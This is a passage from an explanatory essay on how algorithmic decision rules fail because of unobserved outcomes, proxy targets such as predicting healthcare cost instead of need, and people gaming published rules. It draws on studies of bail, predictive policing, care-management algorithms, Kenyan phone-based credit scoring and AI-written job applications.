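These estimates depend on defendants having been assigned to lenient and strict judges more or less at random within the same court and period. The simulation behind the headline figures requires stronger assumptions than contraction does, because courts following the algorithm's ranking would release some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar records, a step that gives the wrong answer for the 1,000 loan applicants. If New York judges were as perceptive as those loan officers, the true gains would be smaller.

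Later evidence suggests that most judges are not so perceptive. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations, and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. If judges' private impressions are mostly noise, jailed defendants are much like released ones with the same record, and estimating the jailed defendants' outcomes from those of the released is fairly safe. The other 10% of judges may still know something that isn't in the records. The simulated gains also assume that courts follow the ranking. Steging and Zbiegień cite a large randomised trial in which giving judges risk scores had little effect on whom they jailed.

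### Accepting some people at random

A lender can also buy the missing information by lending to some of the applicants it refused. If the bank lends to 20 of the 200 refused applicants, chosen at random, about eight will default. Each of the 20 stands for ten refused applicants, so the bank counts the eight defaults as 80 and estimates a default rate of (64 + 80)/1,000, or 14.4%, which is the true rate. The 20 loans lose about 6,000, compared with 44,000 from lending to everyone. The estimate is rough because there are so few loans, with a standard error of about two percentage points.

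Random acceptance works whatever the officers saw in the interviews, because chance alone decides which of the refused get a loan. It also lets a lender correct its mistakes over time. If a rule wrongly gives high risks to people with thin credit files and the lender refuses them all, no new loan records will reveal the error. Chen and colleagues cite work on how to balance the losses from such experiments against the value of the information they provide. Random acceptance suits small loans, where a mistake costs the lender a known amount of money. A court that released dangerous defendants at random would put other people at risk, and a welfare agency that investigated families at random would intrude on people against whom it had no evidence.

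### Police records that direct police patrols

A group can look safer or more dangerous depending on how a developer treats the same missing outcomes. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people in each of two groups carry illegal goods. Police search 100 people in the first group, only on strong suspicion, and find 20 carriers. They search 400 people in the second group, often on weak suspicion, and find 32. A model trained only on the searches gives the second group the lower risk, 8% against 20%. Rambachan and Roth (2020) call this kind of result "bias reversal" in *Bias In, Bias Out?*. But if the developer counts everyone whom the police did not search as innocent, the second group has the higher risk, 3.2% against 2%.

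Systems that predict where crime will happen usually have the second problem, because they treat an unrecorded offence as if it never happened. If police then patrol where the most offences were recorded, they find more offences there, and the new records lead to more patrols.

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac examined this using drug offences in Oakland, California. They used a national health survey and census data to estimate where drug users lived, and found that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. But drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. They then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold predictive policing software, on police records to generate predictions for each day of 2011. Police following these predictions would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of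 White people, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups.

Lopsided records can produce that result without feedback. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac ran the simulation again and added 20% to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent patrols. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and other places then grew over the year. The simulation shows how the feedback loop works, but not how strong it is in practice, because the researchers chose the 20% figure.

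Critics objected that PredPol did not predict drug crime and that it used crime reports rather than arrests. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by the human rights statistics group HRDAG, Lum replied that the study used drug crime because health surveys measure it independently. Its data did include reports without an arrest, and neighbourhoods also differ in how readily residents call the police. The study was also limited because it used no predictions that PredPol had made for a police force, as The Markup (2021) notes. Companies have released little of that data. In experiments in Los Angeles, the racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the treatment and control conditions. This comparison can show whether the algorithm made existing practice worse, but it cannot detect a bias that both conditions share.

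In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved that the loop can arise even when police record crime honestly. Their model is an urn of balls, each of which represents a past crime record, red for area A and black for area B. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

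If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of patrols that each receives eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting records and on luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split of patrols is equally likely. The system never learns that the areas are alike, because it gathers evidence only where it sends the officer.

Now suppose that a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If patrols were allocated in proportion to crime, B would receive 52.4% of them. If the two areas start with equal records, B receives half the patrols and produces 52.4% of new records. Once B holds 52.4% of all records, it receives 52.4% of patrols and produces 54.8% of new records. The drift stops only when B receives every patrol. But the proof concerns the very long run, and the drift is slow when the rates are this close. If each area starts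 with 100 records, B typically receives about 60% of patrols after about 150,000 patrols.

Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because they are recorded no matter where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues modeled two areas of Oakland, the first of which should receive 56.7% of patrols. When their urn model used only crimes that patrols discovered, it ended up sending every patrol to the first area. When reports and discoveries have equal weight, their equation gives that area about 60% of patrols, which is still too high but much closer. That figure assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both areas, an assumption that Lum's reply gives reason to doubt.

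Their correction discards crime records from each area in proportion to the time officers spend there. If officers spend 90% of their time in A and 10% in B, the department drops 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. If crime rates are equal, the two areas then contribute equal numbers of records (0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9). Like counting each randomly accepted borrower ten times, this makes up for unequal chances of observation. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the corrected predictions varied around the true ratio, while the uncorrected ones swung widely from run to run. The correction works only if officers sometimes visit every area and find crime at its true rate when they do. If they stop more people or make arrests more readily in one area, the department will still overestimate crime there after discarding records.

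## What goes wrong when a rule predicts a stand-in for the outcome that matters?

Sometimes the records contain an outcome for everyone, but not the outcome that matters. A hospital wants to give extra care to the patients who need it most. Its database doesn't record need, so the developer trains the rule to predict what each patient will cost. Need is the goal outcome and cost is the proxy target. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) list other common pairs in *Ground(less) Truth*. For example, employers care about job performance, but their tools predict supervisors' reviews.

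### Why a more accurate model does not help

As the first section showed, the score with the smallest average squared error is the average value of the target among people with the same features. If the target is cost, more data and a more flexible formula bring the score closer to the average cost of patients with the same features, but they don't reduce the difference between those patients' average cost and their average need.

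If the errors in the target are random, that difference is close to zero. Suppose that bills for identical patients vary around their need with a standard deviation of 2,000, for reasons unrelated to the patients. The average over 100 such patients has a standard error of 200, and the average over 10,000 has a standard error of 20. Random mistakes in a yes-or-no target don't fully cancel out. If clerks record the wrong outcome in 10% of cases, a true risk of 5% looks like 14% and a true risk of 25% looks like 30%. But the scores stay in the same order, so the developer can correct for the mistakes by moving the cut-off.

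Errors that depend on a person's group or circumstances do not cancel out. Two patients might each need care worth 10,000 a year. One lives near a clinic and costs 10,000. The other has no car, misses appointments and costs 7,000. If the hospital gives extra care to everyone with a predicted cost above 8,000, the first patient gets it and the second does not, even when the cost predictions are perfect. If people with poor access always receive 70% of the care they need, they must need more than about 11,400 of care to qualify, compared with 8,000 for people with good access.

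A cruder model that has no data on access can do better. If the two kinds of patient are equally common, it predicts 8,500 for both, and the hospital helps both.

| Model | Prediction, good access | Prediction, poor access | Average squared error against cost | Average squared error against need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without data on access | 8,500 | 8,500 | 2.25 million | 2.25 million |
| With data on access | 10,000 | 7,000 | 0 | 4.5 million |

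A developer who tests only against cost will choose the second model, which has twice the error against need.

### The care-management study

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra appointments and help from nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, scores and later outcomes for one widely used algorithm, covering 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

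The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

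This happened because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Overall average spending doesn't show this gap, because Black patients in the sample had more illnesses and therefore cost more ($8,442 against $7,540).

To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer list by replacing White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no hospital knows in advance, so it measures the size of the bias rather than what a new algorithm would achieve.

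A second experiment gives a more realistic figure. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models, again without race, that differed only in the target they predicted. They then tested each model on patients held out of training.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
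| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the top group nearly doubled when the model predicted illness instead of cost. A buyer who looked only at overall performance might have thought the choice of model unimportant, because all three did reasonably well at finding both costly and ill patients.

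Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted illness at each score.

The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same pattern. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. When the maker and the researchers had the algorithm predict an index that combined cost and health instead of cost alone, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

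These results depend on counting diagnoses, which patients receive only if they see a doctor. If Black patients see doctors less often than they need to, the count understates their illness and the true gap is larger. The maker had a reason to predict cost, since care management is partly meant to save money. A hospital that cares only about savings could defend that choice, though it should then predict avoidable costs.

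### Practice since the study

Nobody has published a count of how many health systems changed the outcome their algorithms predict. Obermeyer (2024) told a US Senate committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* that many of the biased algorithms were still in use, and that many developers still sold cost predictions as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs".

New systems also predict cost. In December 2024 the University of California, Los Angeles began choosing Medicare Advantage patients for a proactive care programme by highest predicted cost. (Medicare Advantage is a form of public insurance for older people.) UCLA Health's *Evaluation of MA Proactive Care Program Using Cost Prediction Model* describes a trial in which the health system lists the 500 patients with the highest predictions each month, contacts a random 250 and puts the rest on a waiting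 list. The programme's stated goal is to reduce the use of care, which cost matches more closely than it matches need. But patients who already receive too little care will still tend to rank low. Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI Helps Managed Care Identify High-Risk Patients Sooner and More Precisely* (2025) also reports as progress that AI models found 41% of high-cost patients, compared with 29% for older methods, but this doesn't show that the models found more of the patients in need.

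### When an extra feature makes decisions worse

When a model is trained to predict a proxy, leaving out a feature can make its score more accurate for the outcome that matters. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that this happens when, among people who are alike on all the other features, the feature goes up with the proxy but down with that outcome, or the reverse. Developers usually give a model every feature they have, assuming that useful features improve it and useless ones do no harm.

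For a feature with a straight-line effect, the theorem reduces to a short formula. Among people who are otherwise alike, let *p* be the change in the proxy for each unit of the feature, *g* the change in the goal, and *v* the variance of the feature. Adding the feature changes the average squared error against the goal by

*vp*(*p* − 2*g*).

In the hospital example, poor access lowers cost by 3,000 and leaves need unchanged, so *p* is −3,000 and *g* is 0. Half the patients have poor access, so the variance of this yes-or-no feature is 0.25. The formula gives an increase of 2.25 million, which matches the difference between the two models in the table. The result is positive, meaning the feature does harm, whenever *p* and *g* have opposite signs. It is also positive when they have the same sign but *g* is less than half as large as *p*.

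If the proxy differs from the goal only by independent random error, *p* equals *g* and the change is −*vp*², so the usual advice to include more features is right. But a developer needs data on the goal to calculate *g*, while the records are enough to calculate *p*.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' main example is arrest as a stand-in for crime. Suppose that police catch half of all offences in a heavily policed district and a quarter in a lightly policed one. A man from each district has two past arrests, so the first man has committed about four offences and the second about eight. People's habits change, so suppose that the first man will commit three more offences and the second four. The expected number of future arrests is then 1.5 for the first man and one for the second. A rule that uses the district will correctly give the first man the higher risk of arrest, although he will commit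 fewer crimes. A rule that uses only past arrests will give both men the same score.

The researchers then used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county to compare two models that predicted re-arrest. One used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Because nobody knows who actually committed further crimes, the researchers simulated offending under a range of assumptions. The model without location did better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to re-offend than otherwise similar people, and worse if they were sufficiently more likely to. The result depends on an assumption that can't be checked against the arrest records, so the test doesn't show that courts should leave location out.

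For health care, the researchers could check the result against a measure of the goal. They used a synthetic version of the care-management data, which imitates the original records to protect patients' privacy, and trained two models to predict cost. One used all 150 features, and the other used only the 128 about current health, leaving out past costs and demographic facts. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases and more Black patients.

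This qualifies the advice to focus on the target and not on the inputs, given in the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations. Changing the target fixes the problem more directly when better data exist, but when they don't, choosing the inputs carefully can still reduce the harm.

### Clicks as a stand-in for what users value

Social media companies rank posts by how likely a user is to click, watch or comment, and treat these actions as a sign of what the user wants. Suppose 12% of viewers click on an angry rumour and 8% on a careful news report. A quarter of those who open the rumour are glad they did, compared with three-quarters of those who open the report. Ranking by clicks puts the rumour first, although the report satisfies 6% of viewers and the rumour only 3%. More click data would not correct the ranking, because it would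 only make the estimates of 12% and 8% more precise.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared a feed that maximised engagement with feeds that people built around stated values. The 20 participants, American social media users aged 19 to 24, said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, considers unreliable. Each participant then built an ideal feed for an imaginary person, a task the researchers chose so that participants would feel less pressure to give respectable answers about themselves. These feeds were higher in quality than the engagement feed, and participants found them more satisfying.

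This is weak evidence about feeds in general because the sample was small, the researchers excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, and participants judged feeds they had made themselves. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its participants were interviewed about what they wanted, and they preferred feeds built from those interviews 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time. A structured manual method of collecting preferences had no clear advantage over the baseline (33% against 28%). How a company asks people what they want may therefore matter as much as whether it asks.

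*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a much larger field experiment, compared five algorithms with social aims to platforms' default rankings among 9,386 users. The algorithms reduced polarization and significantly affected positive user experiences and active time, but had no significant effect on the other seven main outcomes. The experiment shows that changing what a feed ranks by can change how it affects people, though it did not test stated preferences.

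Stated preferences are also a proxy, because people may report what they wish they read rather than what they actually want to read. They are scarce too, since a company cannot ask about every post. And a company that earns money from attention may want engagement whether or not it helps users, in which case clicks are a good proxy for the company's goal even though they are a poor one for the user's.

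### Testing a proxy, and what to do without a measure of the goal

Checking a score against the stand-in it predicts cannot reveal this failure, and the care-management algorithm passed that check. The *Playbook* describes a test that would have caught the failure.

1. Write down which decision the score informs and what an ideal score would measure.
2. Sort people by score into bins, such as tenths or hundredths.
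3. In each bin, average a separate measure of the goal for each group. People with equal scores should have equal averages, especially near the cut-off.
4. Repeat this with other measures of the goal.

The measures used to check a proxy should have different sources of error from the proxy and from one another. Cost depends on how much treatment a patient received, while a blood pressure reading doesn't, though it exists only for patients who had one taken. If every measure comes from people who visited a clinic, agreement among the measures is weak evidence about people who stayed away.

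Sometimes an organisation has to construct a measure of the outcome that matters. Emergency departments often rank patients partly by the resources they are likely to use. At one medical centre, doctors and nurses listed the critical conditions they did not want to miss, and analysts translated the list into diagnoses and test results. The *Playbook* reports that the existing ranking identified these conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) proposes that the developer and the health system carry out this kind of audit together, under independent supervision, before they use an algorithm.

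If the records contain no measure of the goal, an organisation can collect one for a sample of people. The sample may be too small to train a model, but Zanger-Tishler and colleagues note that it can still show which features help. A health survey provided a measure of drug use in Oakland that did not depend on the police.

Organisations that pay people to label cases also need to ask them the right question. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) showed participants pictures and comments. They asked some participants whether certain features were present, such as high sugar content in a school meal, and others whether the item broke a rule against those features. In all four settings, participants were more likely to report a forbidden feature than a broken rule, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets. Models trained on the factual answers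 predicted more violations than human judges did. A platform that removed comments based on such labels would remove too many.

When nobody can measure the goal even for a sample, as with undetected crime, the developer can simulate the goal under a range of assumptions and check whether the choice of features changes. Features with no direct bearing on the goal deserve the most suspicion. If no version of the rule works, the *Playbook* advises suspending or abandoning it. At the least, the developer can accurately describe what the rule predicts. Obermeyer told the Senate committee that a company whose algorithm predicts cost should not be able to claim that it predicts need.

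## What happens when people can change the inputs to suit the rule?

A rule can aim at the right outcome and still fail once people learn what it rewards. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) note that children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to help choose pupils. Parents who hear about this can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. This leaves the child no better prepared, and the number of books stops predicting success. In *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification*, Lechner and Urner (2022) mention people who join a gym to get better health insurance without intending to exercise, and students whose college applications list clubs they never attend.

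This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase, as Frankel and Kartik (2019) point out in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. The law describes one form of performative prediction, in which using a prediction changes the data behind it.

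### A cut-off that people can pay to reach

Hardt and colleagues treat the problem, which researchers call strategic classification, as a game with two moves. First the designer publishes a rule. Then each person, knowing the rule, changes their features if the benefit of acceptance outweighs the burden of changing them. The designer foresees this and picks the rule that will be most accurate after people have responded.

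Suppose a college wants students whose true score is 60 or more out of 100. Admission is worth 1 unit of effort to every applicant, and adding a point to the visible score, for example by learning test tricks, takes 0.1 units. An applicant will therefore add up to ten points to get in, assuming that people who would just break even go ahead. If the college sets its cut-off at 60, everyone with a true score of 50 or more gets in. If it raises the cut-off to 70, it admits exactly the applicants whose true score is 60 or more.

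The higher cut-off restores accuracy but makes qualified people worse off. Someone with a true score of 65 used to get in without giving anything up and now has to give up 0.5. Someone with a true score of 60 has to give up 1, which is as much as admission is worth.

Real rules use many features, which makes the designer's problem harder. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for cases like the books, where the cost of a change is the price of the new features minus the price of the old ones. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it quickly in every case. They also tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. Spammers can't easily change some features, such as a link to malicious software, because the link is the purpose of the message. The method beat a standard classifier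 even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

### Gaming and improvement

The college example assumes that applicants raise their scores without learning more of the subject. If they raised their scores by learning it, the college would want to admit them. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, call a response improvement if changing the features causes a better outcome, and gaming if it changes only the prediction.

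In their example, a software company favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Suppose that half of past applicants contributed, and that 70% of contributors were good engineers, compared with 40% of the others, so 55% were good overall. If the whole gap exists because contributing builds skill, 70% will be good engineers once everyone contributes. If it exists only because skilled people like to contribute, the share will stay at 55%, and the company will no longer be able to use contributions to tell applicants apart.

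Both explanations fit the company's records equally well, so the company can't tell which is right by building a better prediction model. It needs causal knowledge, for instance from an experiment in which it pays some engineers to contribute and then tests their skill. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is, in general, at least as hard as working out which variables cause which, because any reliable procedure for designing such rules could also be used to discover the causes.

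A rule can encourage people to improve the outcome even if it uses features that don't cause that outcome. A test score is a result of knowledge, not a cause of it, but a rule based on the score will still make people study if studying is the easiest way to raise it. People's responses depend on how hard each option is as well as on the causal structure.

Xie, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, model that choice for students who can either study or hire someone to sit the exam for them. Suppose that 80% of qualified students pass, along with 30% of those who study without becoming qualified, and that studying succeeds half the time. A student who studies then passes with probability

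0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55%.

A hired expert passes 80% of the time, the same as a qualified student. If the college catches 30% of cheats, cheating works with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, slightly better than studying. If it catches half of them, the probability drops to 40%. Raising the cut-off can have the opposite effect. In the model, if the chance that studying succeeds and the chance of catching a cheat add up to at least 100%, a higher cut-off always moves people from studying to cheating, because the advantage of studying shrinks as passing gets harder.

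### Who pays for a higher cut-off

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) measure the harm to qualified people by the average cost to them of being accepted, which the paper calls the social burden. If the true scores of qualified applicants are spread evenly from 60 to 100, a quarter of them are below a cut-off of 70. Reaching the cut-off costs them 0.5 on average, so the burden across all qualified applicants is 0.125, compared with zero at a cut-off of 60. Milli and colleagues prove that whenever features that indicate a better outcome cost more to acquire, any rule that is more accurate than one designed without regard to gaming also imposes a larger burden. An institution can choose a cut-off between the two extremes, but the earlier research had looked only at accuracy.

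The burden is also unequal when some people find it harder to change their features. Suppose a second group pays 0.2 a point, perhaps because its members can't afford a test-preparation course. They will add at most five points, but the college must use the same cut-off for everyone.

| Cut-off | Lower-cost group gets in from | Higher-cost group gets in from | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 55 | Admits unqualified people from both groups |
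| 65 | 55 | 60 | Admits unqualified people from the lower-cost group |
| 67 | 57 | 62 | Admits unqualified people from the lower-cost group and rejects qualified people from the higher-cost group |
| 70 | 60 | 65 | Rejects qualified people from the higher-cost group |

At a cut-off of 70, the college rejects qualified members of the higher-cost group whose true scores are between 60 and 65. No cut-off avoids mistakes. If the groups are equally large and their scores evenly spread, every cut-off from 65 to 70 produces the same number of mistakes, and the college's choice only affects who benefits or suffers from them. A lender that worries more about making bad loans than missing good ones would choose 70. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, show that the pattern in the third row is typical. When one group faces higher costs, the designer's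 best rule wrongly admits some of the lower-cost group and wrongly excludes some of the higher-cost group, even if the designer knows everybody's costs.

Subsidising the disadvantaged group can make things worse. Hu and colleagues prove that a subsidy sometimes benefits only the designer, as the college example shows. Suppose the college most wants to avoid rejecting qualified people, so it uses a cut-off of 65. It then subsidises the higher-cost group until that group also pays 0.1 a point. Both groups now respond alike, so the college can raise the cut-off to 70 and make no mistakes. A member of the subsidised group with a true score of 62 used to pay 0.6 for three points and now pays 0.8 for eight. The other group also faces a higher cut-off, and nobody in either group is better off. The college gains as long as the subsidy costs less than the mistakes did.

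A rule can burden one group more than another even if raising a score by one point is equally hard for everyone. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than White borrowers who repaid. If a lender raised its cut-off to guard against gaming, creditworthy Black applicants would therefore have to raise their scores further, on average, than creditworthy White applicants. The analysis used real scores and repayment records, but the researchers made an assumption about how hard it is to raise a score.

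### Giving manipulable data less weight

In the college example, everyone in a group can add the same number of points, so a higher cut-off for that group undoes the gaming completely. This fix fails when people differ in their ability to game and the designer can't see who is good at it. A high score may then come from merit or from skill at gaming. Frankel and Kartik study how much weight a designer should give to such a score.

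In their model a person's visible score is *m* + *bg*, where *m* is merit, *g* is the person's gaming ability and *b* is the weight that the designer gives to the score. A larger weight makes gaming more worthwhile. The designer multiplies the score by *b*, adds a constant, and wants the result to match merit. Suppose that merit has a variance of 1, gaming ability has a variance of 0.875, and the two are unrelated. With the best constant, the average squared error is

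(1 − *b*)² + 0.875*b*⁴.

The first term is the loss from using too little of the information about merit, and the second comes from gaming.

| Weight | How the designer arrives at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the score | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | Commits in advance to a low weight | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | Refits the rule to new data until the weight stops changing | 0.30 |
| 1 | Fits the rule to data from before anyone gamed it | 0.88 |

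Refitting removes most of the damage but stops at too high a weight. At 0.7 the designer makes the best use of the data that people now produce. A slightly lower weight would waste very little of that information, and it would reduce gaming, which would improve the data. But the lower weight is hard to keep. Once the weight is 0.6 and people game less, refitting would give a weight of about 0.76, and adopting that weight would bring the gaming back. Competition makes restraint harder, since a bank that deliberately underused credit scores would lose out to rivals that didn't. Frankel and Kartik suggest that this could justify government intervention. Their argument assumes that all the extra effort is gaming, and it would be weaker if some of it were improvement.

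Refitting can also produce very large errors before it settles. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, simulated a case in which the most informative behaviour was also the easiest to fake. The ordinary rule's squared error was 0.27 before people responded to it and 3,961 afterwards. The first refit reduced this to 626 and the second to 8.4, but even after 1,000 refits the error was slightly above the 1.94 achieved by a rule that allowed for gaming from the start. They chose the numbers to show how badly standard methods can fail, so the case isn't typical.

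### The experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues then tested their method on people. Many lenders in Kenya offer small loans through apps that estimate creditworthiness from how applicants use their phones. The researchers could not legally make loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid cash rewards. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and surveyed them to collect the facts that the rules would predict, including income and score on an intelligence test.

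The experiment had three stages.

1. In weeks without incentives, the app recorded how people normally used their phones.
2. In other weeks, it offered randomly chosen participants money to change one behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text message sent. The size of the response showed how costly that behaviour was to fake.
3. Finally, it offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whom a rule classified as, for example, high earners. Chance determined whether a participant faced an ordinary rule or one adjusted for the measured costs, and whether the app revealed the formula.

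Text messages were much easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing communication was easier to manipulate than incoming. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. To predict income, the ordinary rule added 0.63 US cents for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.40 for each outgoing text. The robust rule reduced the weight on outgoing calls slightly, to 0.54, and the size of the weight on outgoing texts much more, to 0.11. It also used evening texts instead of incoming texts.

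The table gives the typical error in the payment (the root mean squared error), averaged over rules for income, intelligence and phone activity.

| Situation | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for gaming | $3.70 | $3.75 |
| Reward offered, formula secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Reward offered, formula revealed | $4.93 | $4.31 |

The robust rule did slightly worse than the ordinary rule when nobody had a reason to game it, but 13% better when participants knew the formula. Revealing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%, while replacing a secret ordinary rule with a public robust one raised the error by only 8%.

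Both rules were poor predictors. The average payment was about $3, so the typical error was as large as the payment, and the three-feature model of income explained less than 2% of the variation between people. The experiment is good evidence that a designer can measure manipulation costs and that allowing for them helps, but weaker evidence that a lender with an accurate model would gain as much. Few organisations could run such an experiment before every launch, but asking people to predict the responses may be a cheaper substitute. When the researchers asked 177 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how participants would respond, the costs implied by their predictions were too low but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs.

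### Job applications written by AI

Text messages in Kenya were a weak signal because anyone could send more of them. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, by Cofone and Strandburg, explains the general principle with an employer who wants to promote a hard worker. The employer learns nothing from a promise to work hard, because lazy employees can make it too. Several weeks of hard work are more informative because lazy people find them harder, although some people will slack off after the promotion.

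A carefully tailored cover letter used to be more like the weeks of work, because it took time and was easier for an able and interested applicant to write. Language models have made it easy for everybody. In the college example, if the cost of a point fell from 0.1 to 0.01, every applicant could add 100 points and no cut-off would separate them.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this change on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short projects. In actual hiring on the site, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers whose applications were tailored to the job before language models became available, but not afterwards. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written applications carried no information about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in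 the bottom fifth 14% more often.

When a language model also does the screening, applicants may gain from using one even if their letters contain nothing new. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models tend to prefer their own CVs to those written by people, even when the quality is similar. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own CVs. An applicant who can guess which model the employer uses can therefore benefit without knowing the employer's criteria. Simple countermeasures cut the bias by more than half.

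### Should the rule be secret?

Designers often argue that publishing a rule invites people to game it, as Cofone and Strandburg describe. The US tax authority keeps secret both the formula that helps it choose tax returns to audit and the resulting scores. Credit bureaus object that borrowers who understood how they were scored would hide risky behaviour, and insurers have used similar arguments to keep their pricing models from a consumer group.

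Colombia's government used a poverty score to decide who could receive welfare benefits, and local officials eventually learned the formula. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Camacho and Conover, which found that subsequent manipulation of the scores amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover also mention anecdotes of families hiding possessions and borrowing children to look poorer.

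Cofone and Strandburg reply that the threat is real but often overstated, because gaming requires several things at once. The features must be only loosely related to what the decision-maker cares about. People must be able to change them, and a better decision must be worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. They must know enough about how the rule combines features to move the score in their favor. And the change must leave them no more deserving than before. An applicant can't alter her height, for example, and a borrower who learns that paying bills on time raises her score may become a better risk by doing so. Gaming can even correct a rule's errors, as when a job applicant changes a name that would have triggered a biased prediction.

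They also argue that disclosure is a matter of degree. A court can reveal that its tool predicts re-arrest, for example, because no defendant can change which outcome the tool predicts. The same kind of disclosure would expose an algorithm that is sold as predicting need but actually predicts cost. A lender can list the features its model uses without giving their weights. Canadian banks have published how they assess mortgage risk, and their assessments depend on facts that are hard to fake, such as income and employment.

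The Kenyan results fit this view. Participants who wanted to look like high earners but did not know the formula made slightly fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. Those who saw the formula changed their behavior in the direction it rewarded. Both responses were small enough to be due to chance. But Hardt and colleagues warn against relying on secrecy, because formulas leak and outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. European law also requires some explanation of automated decisions.

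Two parts of Cofone and Strandburg's reply now look weaker. They expect complex rules to be hard to game because a person would have to coordinate many changes, but a language model can rewrite every line of a CV at once. They also consider falsified data a minor threat because the people being judged rarely record the data themselves. In Colombia, however, the local officials who had access to the formula were close enough to the records to exploit it. Before deciding what to publish, an agency therefore needs to ask which features applicants can change, who enters the data, and what those people stand to gain.

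### People who do not respond as the model predicts

A designer who defends against gaming has to guess how people will respond, and most of this research assumes that they calculate costs and benefits perfectly. Lechner and Urner note that observations of real behaviour don't support that assumption. The college that raised its cut-off to 70 relies on the same assumption. If nobody games the test, the college rejects every qualified applicant with a true score between 60 and 70.

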